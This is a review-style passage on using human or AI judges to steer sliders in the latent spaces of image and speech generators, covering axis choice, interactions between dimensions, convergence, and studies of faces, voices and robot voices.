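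A typical description mentions several changes at once, such as snow, a bluer sky and a colder look. To separate them, the researchers assumed that directions add up like words, so that the direction for "tall red building" is roughly the sum of those for "tall", "red" and "building". They then found the word directions E that minimize

‖WE − D‖² + λ‖E‖².

Each row of D is one of the original directions, and the matching row of W has a 1 for every word in that direction's description and a 0 for every other word. The second term, with λ set to 100, shrinks directions with little evidence. If a word never shared a description with another word, its direction would be the average of its n examples multiplied by n/(n + 100). A word used 20 times would keep a sixth of that average, and a word used 300 times would keep three quarters.

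The descriptions contained 2,800 distinct terms, of which 1,372 occurred more than once. New participants then saw a picture changed in four ways and had to pick the change that matched a word. They were right 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Colours and other attributes were easier to recognize than objects, and changes of size or position were the hardest. Accuracy fell to 39% when the researchers applied a direction learned from one kind of scene to another kind. Accuracy was 44% when they averaged the directions for two words and asked for both changes together.

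Schwettmann and colleagues also had people describe 600 of their original directions, 600 from GANSpace and 600 random ones. People used 3,156 different words for the original directions, 2,975 for GANSpace's and 2,316 for the random ones. Different people's descriptions were also most similar in meaning for the original directions, which scored 0.393, against 0.375 for the random ones and 0.343 for GANSpace's. The gaps are small, but GANSpace's low score suggests that people may find it hard to agree on what a direction does even when it has a large effect on the network.

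A vocabulary like this could provide sliders whose names people recognize. But "festive" and "colourful" may point in nearly the same direction, and hundreds of overlapping words are too many to use at once. The researcher would still have to pick a few and check that each one works in the type of picture being studied.

### Axes learned from similarity judgements

People can also define axes without using words. Wei, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *CoCoG*, used a public collection of choices in which participants had looked at three objects and picked the odd one out. They trained a network to convert an image's CLIP embedding into 42 concept scores, c. The similarity of images i and j is the dot product S_ij = c_i · c_j, and the model's probability that i and j are the most similar pair, leaving k as the odd one out, is

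exp(S_ij) / (exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk)).

If an apple and a loaf of bread each score 2 on "food", a hammer scores 0, and all three score 0 on every other dimension, the model picks the hammer as the odd one out with a probability of 96%. Training adjusts the scores to fit people's choices while keeping most scores near zero. The best version predicted 64.1% of new choices, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Because people disagree with each other, no model could predict more than about 67.2%. Using more than 42 dimensions brought little improvement. A program then named the dimensions from a list of about 23,000 words, giving names such as "home tools", "baked food" and "plant".

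One diffusion model generates a CLIP embedding that fits the scores, and a second generates an image from that embedding. Wei and colleagues present this as a way to manipulate people's similarity judgements, but they ran no new experiments with people, so the effect on judgements is a prediction of their model.

The original system would also be hard to use for GSP, because it can't change one concept while keeping the rest of the image fixed. Wei, Zou and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this problem in *CoCoG-2* and propose that the researcher write a penalty that grows as the chosen concept moves away from its target. The researcher can add a second penalty for departing from the original image. At each step of generation, the computer moves the embedding slightly in the direction that lowers the total penalty. *CoCoG-2* reports that this kind of guidance is unstable and can fail, so its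 method repeats the correction several times per step.

The 42 dimensions describe differences between everyday objects, so they would suit a search for "dangerous" or "edible" better than a search for trustworthy faces, because all faces belong to the same category.

### How many axes to keep

A chain completes more sweeps when it has fewer axes. With ten sliders, a chain of 2,000 trials completes 200 sweeps, but with all 64 of the sliders that Cherep and colleagues trained for each kind of image, it would complete only 31. The limit is tighter for human participants, whose 50-step chains make five sweeps of ten sliders but less than one of 64. Using fewer sliders doesn't guarantee convergence, though. Gemini 3 Flash's chains had ten sliders for both art and objects. The art chains converged poorly, and the object chains had a median R-hat of 1.15.

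The discarded dimensions still influence the map, because they have to take some value. Write r for the discarded dimensions and r₀ for the values at which the researcher fixes them. The chain then samples from

π(z | r₀) ∝ exp(γ ℓ(z, r₀)),

which can differ from the map that would result if r were free to vary. Suppose a judge with γ equal to 1 is asked for "wise" and gives a utility of 1 to an old face with glasses and 0 to every other face. If the only slider switches glasses on or off and the face is always young, half the samples will have glasses, and the judge will seem not to care about them. If the face is always old, 73% will have glasses. With a second slider for age, the figure is 65%.

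R-hat can't reveal such a gap, because all the chains are missing the same dimensions. Poor ratings may hint at one, but they can have other causes. Harrison and colleagues attributed their chains' trouble producing trustworthy-looking faces to the subjectivity of trustworthiness, but the ten components may also have lacked something that people look for. Running the same criterion on a different set of axes could help to tell these explanations apart, as could a test like the one for elderly faces, if the researcher thinks of the right things to test.

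Choosing the axes by hand reintroduces some of the dependence on prior knowledge that adaptive sampling is meant to avoid. Cherep and colleagues discarded 54 of their 64 face sliders before any judge had used them. If one of those controlled an unfamiliar feature that strongly affects how intelligent a face looks, their experiment could not have revealed it. A compromise that needs fewer judgements than using all 64 would be to run short chains on several different sets of ten, then put the sliders that moved furthest from the middle into one longer experiment. This would still miss features that matter only in combination with a slider from another set.

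## How sampling captures interactions between dimensions

A feature that matters only in combination with another is easy to miss when people judge one dimension at a time. A researcher could hold every slider but one at its middle position, find out which settings of the free slider suit the concept, do the same for each of the other sliders, and combine the results. This gives the right map if the judge's utility is a sum of separate terms,

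ℓ(z) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + … + f_d(z_d),

because exp(γℓ(z)) is then a product with one factor per dimension, and the researcher can measure each factor on its own. This is the independence assumption. Under it, the effect of moving one slider is the same wherever the others are.

The assumption that dimensions are independent can easily be wrong. *Identifying category representations for complex stimuli using discrete Markov chain Monte Carlo* gives the example of olive oil, where people may prefer large containers for cheap oil and small ones for expensive oil. Whether a large container is better then depends on the price of the oil. The paper also points out that a very quiet voice and a very loud one can both sound upset, but two peaks on one dimension are compatible with independence, since the function f for each dimension can have any shape.

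### Two colours that have to match

Suppose an outfit generator has two settings, jacket colour and trouser colour. Each can be navy or grey, and the criterion is "suit". A judge with γ equal to 1 gives a utility of 2 to any outfit whose colours match and 0 to any other. Since exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, the weights of the four outfits sum to 16.78. Each matching outfit has a probability of 7.39/16.78, or 0.44, and each mismatched one 0.06.

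The table compares this map with the results of two experiments in which the judge picks a colour for one garment at a time. The other garment's colour is random in the first experiment and always navy in the second.

| Outfit | True map | Other garment random | Other garment navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy jacket, navy trousers | 44% | 25% | 78% |
| Grey jacket, grey trousers | 44% | 25% | 1% |
| Navy jacket, grey trousers | 6% | 25% | 10.5% |
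| Grey jacket, navy trousers | 6% | 25% | 10.5% |

In the first experiment, the judge picks navy half the time for each garment, so the judge seems to have no preference in either dimension. In the second, the judge picks navy 88% of the time for each garment. Multiplying these figures ranks the grey suit last of the four outfits, although it is tied for the best.

A GSP chain gets the right answer because the judge always sees the other garment in its current colour. If the jacket is grey, the judge makes the trousers grey 88% of the time. About once in eight steps, the judge picks the other colour, and the next choice usually changes the other garment to match. Over a long run, the chain spends 44% of its time on each suit. In MCMCP, the judge compares whole outfits, prefers either suit to a mismatched outfit 88% of the time, and chooses evenly between the two suits. Neither method requires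 the researcher to know in advance that the colours interact.

The same reasoning works with more dimensions. Any two points can be compared by changing one dimension at a time to get from the first to the second, and multiplying the probability ratios of the steps. But each ratio has to be measured with the other dimensions at their values for that step, and sweeps from a single starting point provide only the ratios for changing one dimension from that point. For the four-by-four boards of red and blue tiles in *Using Natural Language and Program Abstractions to Instill Human Inductive Biases*, that would be 16 ratios for 65,536 possible boards. A plain red board and a checkerboard both follow a simple rule, so whether a tile should be red depends on its neighbours, and participants could hardly have judged one tile without seeing the other fifteen.

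### What reverse correlation can recover

Reverse correlation also varies every dimension at once, so its data contain interactions, but the usual analysis loses them by reporting only an average. Suppose navy is coded as −1 and grey as +1, and the judge chooses between two random outfits on each trial. The colours match in 69% of the chosen outfits and 31% of the rejected ones. But navy and grey are equally common in both groups, so every average is zero and the template is empty.

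The interaction reappears if the researcher multiplies the two codes for each outfit before averaging. The product is +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, and it averages 0.38 among the chosen outfits and −0.38 among the rejected ones. Vision scientists call this a second-order analysis, which compares the covariances of the chosen and rejected stimuli rather than their means. A covariance measures how strongly two dimensions vary together.

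*The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations* (Neri, 2018) used both analyses to study how people detect a simple bar. On each trial, observers saw two rows of 13 thin bars with random brightness and said which row had an extra-bright middle bar. In another version, the middle bar could be either extra bright or extra dark, so an average over trials could cancel out. A judge who applies a linear template should produce no second-order pattern. Observers came close to this at high contrast, but at low contrast their judgements were markedly nonlinear. *Dynamic Reweighting of Auditory Modulation Filters* similarly notes that if a listener responds to correlations within a sound, the first-order average no longer shows what the listener is listening for.

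The second-order analysis needs a lot of data. Thirteen bars form 78 pairs, and Neri collected more than 10,000 trials from a typical observer in each task. Ten sliders form 45 pairs, but StyleGAN's 512 coordinates form 130,816. Neri's analysis stops at pairs because combinations of three or more can't be estimated reliably in practice.

A second-order pattern can also appear without any interaction. Suppose the earlier judge, whose utility for "trustworthy" is 0.8 × smile − 0.6 × age, is perfectly consistent and accepts only the best 16% of random faces. An older face then needs a bigger smile to be accepted, so smile and age are correlated among the accepted faces. They are less strongly correlated among the rejected faces, and the two covariances differ by 0.21. The covariances would be equal only if the judge accepted half the faces. MCMCP and GSP avoid this problem if the choice rule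 holds. When utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each dimension, the dimensions are independent in the stationary distribution, so a correlation in a long chain from one judge is evidence of an interaction.

### How a summary can hide an interaction

Published results may leave out an interaction that the sampler found, because they often summarize a map by the median setting of each slider. In a long chain for "suit", each garment would be navy half the time and grey half the time. Summarizing each garment separately would give results as flat as those of the first one-colour experiment.

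Cherep and colleagues present most of their results as medians, with 0.5 meaning no preference. When GPT-5.4 judged which photographs looked "authentic", the slider for film grain had a median of 0.50, and the middle half of the samples lay between 0.26 and 0.73. Random choices would give almost the same numbers. The model may have ignored film grain, or it may have preferred grain in black-and-white pictures and disliked it in colour ones, and the median can't distinguish these possibilities. Cherep and colleagues also calculated the correlations between sliders, and found that methods based on one slider at a time disagreed most with sampling where those correlations were strongest.

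The correlations can arise even though these sliders are trained to push an image's CLIP embedding in perpendicular directions. That training only affects how the image changes, and judges can still prefer some combinations of changes to others. For example, a jacket and a pair of trousers can be changed separately, but a judge may want them to match.

Correlations can also arise because two sliders have overlapping effects. The "eyeglasses" slider also seems to add facial hair, so a judge who wants a light beard might lower the "beard" slider whenever the "eyeglasses" slider is high. The two settings would be negatively correlated in the map, even though the judge sees no connection between glasses and beards.

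Some interactions disappear if the researcher chooses different axes. If the jacket and trouser colours varied continuously and only the difference between them mattered, one slider could control the difference and another could shift both colours together. The judge's utility would depend only on the first slider. For a different criterion, such as "jacket that stands out in a crowd", the original sliders would be better. No single set of axes can remove the interactions for every criterion, and the researcher doesn't know before the search what the interactions are.

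### Why correlated dimensions slow the chain

When dimensions interact strongly, GSP still converges to the right map, but it takes longer. Suppose the concept is a Gaussian cloud in two dimensions, x and y, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a correlation of 0.9 between them. When the judge sets x, the answer varies around 0.9y with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.9²), or 0.44. The judge then sets y, which varies around 0.9 times the new x by the same amount. After a full sweep, the chain's expected position is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 times its old one, so successive sweeps have a correlation of 0.81. A chain that starts three standard deviations from the centre is, on average, still about one standard deviation away after five sweeps.

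A sweep along one axis through the centre of the cloud would be much quicker but would give the wrong spread. With y fixed at zero, x has a standard deviation of only 0.44, compared with 1 across the whole cloud. If the researcher combined the two axes as if they were independent, the map would be a round cloud. The real cloud is long and thin, with a standard deviation of 1.38 along its length and 0.32 across it.

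| Correlation between x and y | Correlation between successive sweeps | Sweeps per independent sample | Spread of x on a sweep through the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.7 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 9.5 | 0.44 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 99.5 | 0.14 |

With a correlation of 0.9, a chain of 40 slider settings makes 20 sweeps but is only about as informative as two independent samples. One remedy is to run a short pilot, apply principal component analysis to the points the judges chose, and use the resulting directions as new sliders for that criterion. The pilot has to be long enough to show how the chosen points are distributed.

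A chain can also be slow when the dimensions don't interact. In the hybrid method that Cherep and colleagues used, a slider stays in place whenever the judge rejects the proposed image. With GPT-5.4 judging authenticity, the median acceptance rate was 41%, and the correlation between successive samples averaged 0.58. With Gemini 3 Flash judging art, the figures were 7% and 0.88. Rejected proposals probably account for much of the difference in correlation.

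### Crossing between separate peaks

The navy suit and the grey suit are two separate peaks, and a GSP chain has to pass through a mismatched outfit to get from one to the other. The judge allows this about once in eight steps when γ is 1, but only about once in 400 steps when γ is 3. Chains in most human experiments are far shorter than 400 steps. Aggregation acts like a higher γ, so it makes a chain more likely to get stuck at one peak.

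Peaks that differ in only one dimension, such as those for red and green apples that differ only in hue, are less of a problem in GSP because a single slider movement can take the chain from one to the other.

A trapped chain gives a misleading map, since someone who saw only a navy chain would conclude that suits are navy. Running several chains from random starting points would reveal both colours, and R-hat would be high. But the number of chains at each peak doesn't show how probable the peaks are. If the judge found the grey suit clearly worse than the navy one but far better than a mismatch, about half the chains would still end up grey, because in the first trial the judge usually matches whichever garment the computer has left fixed.

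MCMCP can cross the gap with an occasional large jump. If one proposal in ten is a random outfit, a chain on the navy suit moves directly to the grey one about once in 80 trials, no matter how high γ is. This works well with four outfits, but in the stick-figure space a random jump would almost never land on a giraffe.

A researcher can also collect the peaks that different chains have found and ask judges to choose between them directly. If the judges follow the ratio rule, their choices show the relative heights of the peaks. The choices don't show how wide the peaks are, so the researcher would still need the chains to estimate how much of the concept belongs to each peak.

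### Sad, happy and angry voices

Harrison and colleagues also looked for interactions in their study of emotional speech. They gave listeners seven sliders to alter recordings of a woman reading three emotionally neutral sentences. One changed the duration, from 80% to 120% of the original. Three controlled the level, range and slope of the pitch, and another added small random irregularities to the pitch, which make a voice sound hoarse. The last two controlled the speed and depth of a regular wavering in loudness.

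Each of the 110 participants worked on one emotion. They read a description of a situation, such as an irrevocable loss for sadness, and then made the sentences sound as sad, happy or angry as they could. Each person completed two chains of 21 steps (three sweeps). All chains started from the unaltered recording because random settings often sounded unrealistic.

On average, sad voices were slow and hoarse, with a narrow pitch range. Happy voices were fast and high, and angry ones were fast and low with a falling pitch. Another 161 people used a four-point scale to rate how well the recordings expressed each emotion. The recordings improved during the first sweep and then levelled off, with the intended emotion scoring about 0.9 points higher than the other two.

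In the samples for sadness, duration and pitch irregularity had a correlation of 0.28, so slower voices also tended to be hoarser. For anger and happiness, this correlation was close to zero. Pitch level and pitch slope were positively correlated for all three emotions, probably not because the two sliders had overlapping effects. Flattening the falling pitch also raised the sentence's average pitch, so a listener aiming for a particular average would have lowered one slider after raising the other, producing a negative correlation.

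The result for sadness is weaker than it looks. If each of the roughly 73 chains per emotion counts as one independent observation, a correlation of 0.28 is clearly different from zero, but its difference from a correlation of zero for another emotion falls just short of the usual standard for significance. The common starting point could also have contributed, because duration and hoarseness both increase as a sad chain moves away from the neutral recording. If the analysis included the first sweep, this shared movement would create a positive correlation even if the listener's preferences about the two were independent. The same could be true of pitch level and slope, which both rose for happiness and fell for anger.

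Differences between listeners could have the same effect. Some listeners may think of sadness as slow and hoarse, while others imagine a milder sadness that is neither. Their pooled samples would show a correlation even if nobody's judgement of hoarseness depended on speed. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2013), in *Cognitive Tomography Reveals Complex, Task-Independent Mental Representations*, found that people's expectations about faces differ greatly from one person to another but stay the same for each person across two tasks. If the same is true of voices, it would be worth calculating the correlation separately for each listener. But each listener in the emotion study set every slider only six times, which is too few to do this.

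### Pleasant chords

The study of musical chords by Harrison and colleagues provides stronger evidence of interactions. Each chord had three notes, and two sliders controlled how far the upper notes were above the lowest one. Each distance could be from 0.5 to 11 semitones, including values between piano keys. The researchers ran 50 chains of 40 steps from random starting chords, and 134 people took turns making the chords as "pleasant" as possible.

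Taken separately, the distances had peaks at whole numbers of semitones, as in Western tuning, with the strongest at 4 and 7 and dips at 1 and 6. The joint map showed which distances go together, with peaks at 4 and 7 (a major triad), 3 and 8 (the same kind of chord with a different note at the bottom), and 7 and 10 (a dominant seventh chord with one note missing). The separate distributions could not have shown these pairings. For example, distances of 7 and 8 each belong to a pleasant chord, but a chord that used both would contain two notes only a semitone apart.

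The chains made large leaps around the space without getting trapped, probably because each step used one person's noisy answer and because some peaks share a distance. For example, moving one slider from 4 to 10 turns the major triad into the incomplete seventh chord. In a follow-up experiment, 168 people rated the chords at the five highest peaks as more pleasant than the individual samples, so the peaks were not just an artefact of the smoothing used to draw the map. Most participants in the main experiment were from the United States or India, and the peaks may differ elsewhere because the chords people find pleasant vary between cultures.

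The researchers could see these peaks because they had 1,500 points in only two dimensions, after dropping the first ten steps of each chain. Their experiment on faces had only 15 sweeps for each adjective. Even if every sweep were independent, the standard error of a correlation between two sliders would be about 0.29, as large as the correlation in the sad voices. The faces can still reflect interactions, because the judges saw all ten dimensions together, but there are far too few samples to identify most of them.

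## Maps of face and voice generators

A map with ten sliders can't be drawn on a page the way a map of three-note chords can, so researchers who study faces and voices work with the samples themselves. They ask other people how well the samples fit the criterion, then look for what the samples have in common. Most of these studies appeared between 2020 and 2024 and used generators that are now out of date.

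### Six adjectives in StyleGAN

Harrison and colleagues used GSP to find StyleGAN faces for six adjectives: attractive, fun, intelligent, serious, trustworthy and youthful. Each slider controlled one of the ten principal components described earlier. For each adjective, they ran three 50-step chains from random starting settings. Each new setting was the mean of five people's answers. The 293 participants all lived in the United States, and each made at most one adjustment per chain.

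Another 179 people rated how well each face matched its adjective, giving about 52 ratings per face. The ratings rose quickly during the first sweep and then stayed roughly level. The faces kept changing, so the chains had not settled on one best face for each adjective.

"Trustworthy" was the exception, because its chains never produced faces that raters found especially trustworthy. This also happened in two repeats of the experiment. One had 278 American participants and passed along the peak of the five answers instead of their mean. The other also used the peak but was open to people from any country, and about half of its 269 participants were Indian and 40% American.

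These two repeats also gave a first hint of cultural differences. All three American chains for "intelligent" ended on a white man, while the final faces of the international chains included a woman and a man who was not white. Harrison and colleagues rightly warn against reading much into this. If each chain had an even chance of ending on a white man, all three American chains would do so one time in eight.

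In a further experiment, 332 participants, split by gender, tried to find the person they would most like to date. Most of the final faces were of the opposite sex to the people who made them. This unsurprising result is a useful check on the method. Both groups used the same generator and sliders, so the difference between the faces they made must have come from the participants.

Harrison and colleagues also kept the adjectives but changed the generator, giving 260 people a version of StyleGAN trained on portraits from WikiArt, an online collection of paintings. The results looked like paintings. The researchers thought the
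images still suited the adjectives, but they did not collect ratings to confirm this.

### What the generator contributed

The six adjectives tended to come with a particular sex, and the white faces were numerous. To find out how much of this came from StyleGAN, Harrison and colleagues compared images from four stages of the process:

- 300 photographs from the data used to train StyleGAN, a set of faces from the photo-sharing site Flickr
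- 300 random StyleGAN faces
- 300 random faces in which only the top ten components varied
- 108 faces from the chains, including the 18 starting faces

Raters estimated the age and gender of the person in each image and said whether the person was white, smiling, or wearing glasses, a hat or formal clothes. Together, the 286 raters gave about three answers to each question for each image.

Women and men were about equally common at every stage, with perhaps slightly more women towards the end. But in the training photographs, the men looked somewhat older than 30 on average and the women slightly younger than 30. This gap was wider in StyleGAN's random faces, even before the researchers reduced the space to ten sliders, so the generator had apparently exaggerated it. The men were also more likely to wear glasses and formal clothes, and the women to smile.

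Such a pattern can skew a map of "youthful" towards women even if the judge ignores sex. Suppose half the faces in the slider space are women, and 60% of the women look young but only 40% of the men do. A judge with γ equal to 1 gives young faces a utility of 2 and all others 0. Women then make up 58% of the map. With a sharper judge, the figure approaches 60%, the share of women among the young faces. Three independent chains would all end on a woman about one time in five.

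The same problem affects "serious". A judge who wants a serious face will probably remove the smile, and if the slider that does this also makes the face more masculine, the result will be a serious man. The judge could correct this with a later slider, but wouldn't if they didn't care about the person's sex. Men in a map of "serious" may therefore reflect a stereotype held by the participants, the smiling women in StyleGAN's training data, or both.

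In the chains, faces for "intelligent" often had glasses and formal clothes, while faces for "attractive" and "fun" often had smiles. Harrison and colleagues suggest that these associations help to explain why the "intelligent" faces tended to be men. If participants looked for glasses, the StyleGAN faces that had them would also have tended to be male.

The audit shows that the generator could have caused these patterns, but not how much of each pattern it did cause. Measuring that would require comparing, for example, the proportion of women among the "youthful" faces with the proportion among random faces that look equally young. Not counting the starting faces, the audit has only 15 faces for each adjective. Even if all 15 were independent, the standard error of a proportion would be about 13 percentage points, more than the effect in the example above. Harrison and colleagues recommend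 treating such maps as exploratory and testing any finding in a controlled experiment that doesn't use the generator.

### Emotions in a speech synthesizer

*Exploring emotional prototypes in a high dimensional TTS latent space* (van Rijn, Mertes and colleagues, 2021) applied GSP to the style tokens of GST Tacotron, a speech synthesizer. Each of ten sliders set the weight of one token. The synthesizer used four sets of weights, but these were fairly strongly correlated, so each slider changed its token's weight in all four sets together. The researchers limited the sliders to the range that covered 94% of the weights in the training data, because extreme values distorted the speech.

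The experiment had 45 chains, divided equally among three emotions (anger, happiness and sadness) and also among three neutral sentences. Every chain started with all weights at zero. Each new setting was the median of five people's answers. The researchers stopped after 48 hours, when 130 Americans had completed 39 of the chains, each 20 steps (two sweeps) long.

A separate group of 82 people rated how angry, happy and sad the recordings sounded. Ratings of the intended emotion rose steadily over the 20 steps, while ratings of the other two levelled off or fell. The group didn't rate the starting recordings, or those made with random settings, higher for the intended emotion than for the others. The researchers also applied the final weights from each chain to four new sentences, and these recordings were rated highly too. The weights therefore control a manner of speaking that carries over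 to sentences other than the one people heard when choosing them.

The researchers plotted the style vectors from steps 9 to 20 along their two main directions of variation to see where the emotions were in the latent space. The three emotions formed moderately separate groups, which had begun to appear within the first five steps. The plot's 468 points come from only 39 chains, so it is good evidence that each emotion has a typical region in this synthesizer's latent space, but not good evidence of where those regions end.

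These regions don't closely match the sad, happy and angry voices that Harrison and colleagues found with seven hand-made sliders. Van Rijn and colleagues measured the sound of the recordings from both studies and trained a classifier to recognize the three emotions.

| Recordings used for training | Tested on hand-made sliders | Tested on style tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made sliders | 75.0% | 48.6% or 49.1% |
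| Style tokens | 48.6% or 49.1% | 79.4% |

Guessing would give 33.3%, so only about a third of the classifier's advantage over guessing carried over to the other study. The figures within each study may also be somewhat too high if recordings from the same chain appeared in both the training and test data.

Van Rijn and colleagues offer several explanations. The hand-made sliders may have forced people to use cues they would normally consider secondary. The two studies also had different speakers and texts. Whatever the cause, listeners recognized the emotions in both sets of recordings, so a sad voice from one synthesizer is only one of the ways a voice can sound sad.

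Maurya and Sigurgeirsson (2024), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Approach to Improving Cross-Text Prosody Transfer*, object that the dimensions of a latent space may have no clear meaning for listeners, and that searching the space this way is slow, since 48 hours produced about 40 finished samples. However, the 48 hours is how long the experiment stayed open, and each chain also produced 19 earlier settings.

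Their own participants directly adjusted the pitch, loudness and duration of single words or whole sentences, so that the delivery of a new sentence would suit its text while keeping the style of a reference recording. The 33 participants spent about two minutes on each sample, and raters preferred the adjusted version for its text in 57.8% of comparisons. However, the adjusted versions sounded slightly less natural, and samples tended to sound less natural the longer a participant had worked on them.

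Maurya and Sigurgeirsson also tested whether recordings with similar styles lie close together in the latent space. Among the adjusted recordings, those that listeners found most similar in style to the reference tended to be farther from it in that space. Van Rijn and colleagues used a different synthesizer, so this result doesn't contradict their emotional groups. But it means that distance in a speech model's latent space may be a poor measure of how different two styles sound, at least when the words differ.

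### Voices for faces

Later studies searched for a speaker rather than a speaking style. In *VoiceMe*, van Rijn, Mertes and colleagues (2022) asked people to find voices that matched pictures of faces. The researchers used SpeakerNet, a network trained to recognize who is speaking, to convert recordings of 45,825 people into embeddings. The first ten principal components of these embeddings became the sliders, and a speech synthesizer turned each setting into a voice while keeping speaking style roughly constant.

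The pictures showed 24 actors, each as a photograph, a cartoon and three kinds of painted portrait. Software moved the lips in time with the speech. Each picture had its own chain, which started from a random voice. Each step used the mean of three answers. After 48 hours, 180 people had completed 99 of the 120 chains, each 22 steps long.

Another 110 people rated how well the voices matched the faces, using a five-point scale on which 4 meant "good match". The average rating rose from 2.7 to 4.0 for photographs, less for cartoons, and least for portraits.

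Much of the change involved gender. Average pitch started about the same for male and female faces, but by the end it had fallen into the usual male range for the men and risen into the usual female range for the women. One slider, the second component, had a particularly strong effect on gender.

People also matched more than gender. The voices they chose for different pictures of the same actor were closer to each other in the latent space than to voices chosen for other actors of the same sex. Since the chains had started from different random voices, this shows that people's choices depended on something else they saw in the face. The study doesn't identify what it was, but it could have been the actor's apparent age or build, for example.

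Van Rijn and colleagues also report that the chosen voices moved closer to the actors' real voices during roughly the first ten steps, but gender may explain most of this movement. A random starting voice often has the wrong gender for the face, and correcting that alone should bring it closer to the real voice. A stronger test would check whether the chosen voice was closer to the actor's real voice than to those of other actors of the same sex and age.

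The ten sliders covered only 25.4% of the variation among the speaker embeddings, which may be one reason why the match ratings stopped at 4. *Personalized Voice Synthesis through Human-in-the-Loop Coordinate Descent* (2024) provides some evidence for this. Five people used 16 principal directions to reproduce target voices that they could hear. Their matches were excellent or nearly excellent for easy targets, but a hard target needed more steps, apparently because it depended more on the later components. The test favoured the method because each search began from a voice that had already led to success in a simulation.

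### Voices for robots

The robot study by van Rijn and colleagues had 803 British participants, many more than the other studies, and its space extended beyond human voices. Five of the space's eight sliders came from the principal components of 110 speakers' embeddings. The speech model was trained only on natural speech and could not sound robotic, so the researchers added three sliders: one for speed, one for the choice of effect, such as a flanger, and one for the effect's strength. The generator's latent space therefore covered only the human part of a voice, and the robotic part came from audio processing that the researchers had built by hand.

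The 142 raters found that the voices improved during the first sweep and then changed little. The difference between steps 8 to 10 and steps 13 to 15 was not significant at the study's threshold (p = 0.018), although a small further improvement is possible. Similar robots also tended to receive similar slider settings, with spider-like robots in one part of the space and toy-like robots in another.

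To find out what people perceived in the robots and voices, the researchers had them add their own labels instead of choosing from a fixed list. Ten people in turn labelled each picture or voice, and each could also rate or reject earlier people's labels. This produced 765 different labels for the 175 pictures but only 217 for the 175 voices, because people often reused words such as "friendly", "robotic" and "female" for the voices.

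The researchers then chose 40 labels, and 543 new participants rated how well each one fitted the pictures or the voices. The main contrast in the voice ratings was between humanlike and robotic, and the second was between male and female. These contrasts describe listeners' impressions and may not correspond to single sliders.

The ratings also contained familiar stereotypes. People found feminine-looking robots cute, playful and friendly, and masculine-looking ones assertive and intelligent. Only some of these links carried over to the voices. Assertive-looking robots tended to get male voices (correlation 0.32), but masculine-looking robots showed almost no tendency to get assertive voices (0.09). Listeners found female voices young and cute, but not especially friendly.

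Finally, the researchers gave each robot the voice of the other robot whose picture had the most similar ratings. The 94 people who judged these voices rated them slightly below the robots' own, but the difference was not significant, and both did much better than random voices. Two similar robots may have received nearly the same voice, or each robot may suit a wide range of voices. In either case, an engineer could choose a reasonable voice for a new robot by having people rate its picture, without running another chain.

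### How faces and voices compare

| | Faces for adjectives | Emotional speech | Voices for faces | Voices for robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliders | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Completed chains | 18 | 39 | 99 | 175 |
| Steps per chain | 50 | 20 | 22 | 15 or 16 |
| Answers per step | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| People adjusting | 293 | 130 | 180 | 803 |
| People rating | 179 | 82 | 110 | 142 |
| Signs of levelling off | Ratings, after about one sweep | Groups appeared early, but ratings kept rising | Slider movements shrank early | Ratings, after about one sweep |

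Faces and voices both improved quickly, partly because of the method. In a chain that starts from random settings, some sliders keep those settings until the end of the first sweep. If the sliders don't interact, people have nothing left to correct after that, and each later sweep provides another sample from the map. With a strong interaction, such as the correlation of 0.9 in the earlier example, the first sweep would cover only about a fifth of the distance to the centre. The quick rise in the ratings suggests that interactions this strong were not important for most of the adjectives or robots.

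However, good ratings after one sweep don't show that a chain has explored the whole concept, because a chain trapped at one peak can also produce excellent faces. Some of the studies allow better comparisons between chains than others.

*VoiceMe* gives the clearest evidence that separate chains reach the same region, because its chains for the same actor started from different voices and ended relatively close together. The emotional speech chains also formed groups, but they all started from the same point, so they might not have reached regions farther away. The robot study had only one chain per picture. Harrison and colleagues had three chains per adjective for faces, but did not report a numerical measure of their agreement.

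It's also unclear how many prototypes each adjective has. When five people adjusted the same face slider, their answers usually had a single peak, but this doesn't rule out several peaks in the full map. In the earlier example of suits, the choice of trousers has a single peak once the jacket is fixed, although the full map has two peaks.

An experiment with simpler stimuli shows that one concept can have several peaks. Van Geert and Jacoby had people adjust six-by-six grids of coloured shapes to look as ordered, complex, pleasant or interesting as possible. The shape slider ran from a diamond through a circle to a square. For "ordered", people chose squares 3.6 times as often as chance, diamonds 1.9 times and circles 0.7 times. For "pleasant", they chose circles most often. Each chain of adjustments passed from person to person, so the two peaks for "ordered" may partly reflect differences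 between people.

Van Geert and Jacoby also concluded that colour, shape and size were largely independent, because interactions between them made up less than 2% of the map's entropy. But entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, so even a completely flat map, which shows no preferences, would have about 13 bits on their grid. Theirs had about 12, so only about one bit reflects what people preferred. Interactions account for roughly 0.12 to 0.19 of that bit, a modest but far from negligible share. For example, the most ordered squares were fairly small, while the most ordered diamonds were large enough to touch, perhaps because a diamond fills less of its space than a square of the same width.

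Some concepts may occupy a compact region of latent space while their opposites are scattered. *A generative model to manipulate the memorability of face images* describes two experiments with StyleGAN2 that reliably made faces more memorable but could not reliably make them less so. The proposed explanation is that memorable faces share certain features, whereas faces can be forgettable in many ways. If so, a single direction in latent space would make faces more memorable but not more forgettable, and a chain would have to visit many regions to map forgettable faces.

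*A Consistent but Highly Varied Androcentric Bias in the Visual Representation* used photorealistic reverse correlation to study how people imagine a "typical" person. The images tended to look male but varied greatly from person to person. Averaging them would produce one slightly masculine face and hide those differences.

### Newer generators

Few experiments of this kind have had people adjust the sliders of a newer image generator. When Cherep and colleagues reviewed human GSP studies in 2026, their most recent examples were from 2024, and none used a diffusion model. Van Geert and Jacoby presented their work again at a vision conference in August 2025, but its stimuli are simple patterns drawn by a program. *PriorProbe* uses human chains and a newly built face generator, but its purpose is to estimate each person's expectations about emotions.

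Recent human studies of generated faces more often use fixed sets of stimuli, as in the study of mental illness by Munupatrula and colleagues. Wei's study of beauty used a diffusion model, but with random faces instead of a chain.

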